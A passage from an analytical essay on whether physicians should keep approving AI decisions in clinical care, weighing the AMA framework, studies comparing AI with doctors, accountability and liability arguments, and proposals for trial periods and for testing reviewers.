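The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, released a framework on physicians' role the same week. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and oversight of technology. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) quotes the AMA as saying that the aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today.

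Whyte's remark is a fair objection to the claim that AI could replace doctors entirely, but the August paper covers five cognitive tasks and leaves surgery and childbirth to people. His stronger objections are that many of the studies were simulations or were not blinded, and that some didn't support the paper's thesis. The AMA's members, like the Khoslas, have an interest in the outcome. The AMA's framework also offers no evidence that a doctor's check reduces the errors of an accurate system.

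In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji makes a better argument from the history of efforts to improve hospitals. For decades, hospitals measured whether staff followed procedures associated with good results, and learned that better scores don't always mean healthier patients. Most of the studies in the August paper also measure steps in care, such as whether a diagnosis was correct. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. He wants real-world comparisons that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience before AI replaces clinicians or teams.

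The same standard should apply to human review. Ranji's objection does not establish whether patients do better when a doctor approves each AI decision, and a hospital that requires approval is also relying on a process measure.

Wachter, who had signed the April proposal, accepts much of the August paper. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone supplies the relevant facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that doctors do more than their most visible task, as did the doormen who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived. He also cited the Oxford experiment, in which people using a model did far worse than the model alone. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms, so one might report a bad headache where a real patient would have called it the worst of her life.

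They are right that the experiment has a real limitation, but calling it "just a bad study" goes too far. In the same reply, they rely on AMIE's success at taking histories from patient actors, who were also describing illnesses they didn't have. Their objection also doesn't explain why the Oxford models often chose the wrong course of action even when given the full scenario. Those models are old, so repeating the experiment with real patients and current systems would be more useful than arguing further about the original.

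The August paper also treats older evidence unevenly. According to epocrates, it sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet it relies on the GPT-4 trial. This is partly justified. If an older model beat doctors, a newer one probably would too, but we can infer little about newer models from an older one's loss. However, this reasoning works only for tests that resemble the job.

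### A trial period and a permanent reviewer

Emanuel could sign both papers because they address different questions. The April paper is about what a system must do before it may work alone, and it requires reviewed cases. The August paper is about whether a doctor should keep checking a system that is already better than doctors at the task. Someone can consistently support a trial period for every system and an end to review afterward.

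The August argument depends on something like the April one, because adding a person harms results when AI alone is better, and a clinic has to find out whether that holds for its own patients. Bergman calls local testing "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic sepsis model as the reason. The August argument makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Its comparison with chess, in which computers playing alone had overtaken human-computer teams by 2017, also leaves open whether AI alone is better in a particular clinic. A chess program has the whole board as input and a result within hours, while a prescription program may never receive a record that a second doctor changed the patient's medication.

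Emanuel and Baker-Butler's other analogy is with driverless cars. They write that people driving cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's cars would. This figure is uncertain because deaths are too rare for Waymo's published record to confirm or refute it. California also requires a company to test its cars with a driver before it may remove the driver. The analogy therefore supports ending supervision only after a system has been tested under it.

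Others want a doctor involved permanently, mostly for reasons other than accuracy. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in Annals of Internal Medicine that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Choosing a treatment involves deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and they think someone who will be held accountable for the result weighs those risks differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

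No test score could refute this argument, because it would apply even to a perfect diagnostician. It is persuasive when a frail patient is considering chemotherapy and the right answer depends on what she wants from her remaining time, but much less so for the tenth renewal of a cholesterol drug that suits the patient. Parsons and Rodman also argue that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. By that standard, a doctor who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without time to read them isn't accountable in any useful sense, even though a court might hold her liable.

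*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in The BMJ, describes how this can affect a doctor. An endocrinologist believes that a lump in the thyroid is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she must justify her decision in writing and could face a claim for delay if the tool was right. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who can't reliably carry it. They share the August authors' doubts about reviewers, but see those doubts as a reason to demand more of developers.

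### What would let supervision end?

A trial period needs a rule for when it ends, or it becomes permanent by default. Before the first patient is enrolled, officials could set the acceptable rate of dangerous errors, the number of cases needed to show that the program meets it, and the patient outcomes to track. Agreement with doctors is a poor test by itself, because it penalizes a program for being right when the doctors are wrong.

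The reviewers need testing too. A clinic could estimate c by slipping invented renewals with known faults into a doctor's queue and counting how many she stops. To estimate f, a panel could judge a sample of the recommendations she overruled, without knowing who made each decision. If she stopped only 2 of 50 planted faults, her review would protect almost nobody, and a clean record under her supervision would be weak evidence that the program was safe. The clinic could also have her decide some cases before she sees the program's recommendation, which would prevent automation bias in those decisions but take longer.

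The most direct evidence would come from comparing renewals reviewed before approval with renewals reviewed afterward. Once a program had a good record with low-risk drugs, a clinic could randomly assign half of those renewals to approval in advance and half to a check the next day, then compare side effects, missed doses and hospital visits. This would test the August paper's claim against patient outcomes, as Ranji asks, and show whether approval in advance was worthwhile.

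Supervision can end for one function while it continues for others. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician sets the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or send the patient for help. The clinician still makes the decisions that require judgement about the patient but no longer has to approve each dose. Bergman and colleagues propose licences that expire after a year or two, which would give regulators a regular chance to widen or narrow such limits.

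Waiting indefinitely also has a drawback, because reviewers lose skill when a program does most of the work. Researchers have documented this in endoscopists who became used to AI assistance during colonoscopies. After five years of approving renewals, a doctor may be worse at spotting a bad one than she was at the start. A clinic that wants to keep its reviewers therefore has to give them regular cases to handle without the program.

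Liability, rather than the evidence, may determine whether supervision continues. If the supervising doctor is still liable for the program's mistakes after the trial, she has a strong reason to keep checking each renewal, however good the results. The Bressman plan would make the developer liable for the functions its system performs independently. If a developer refused that liability for blood thinners, officials would have a good reason to keep requiring a doctor's supervision.
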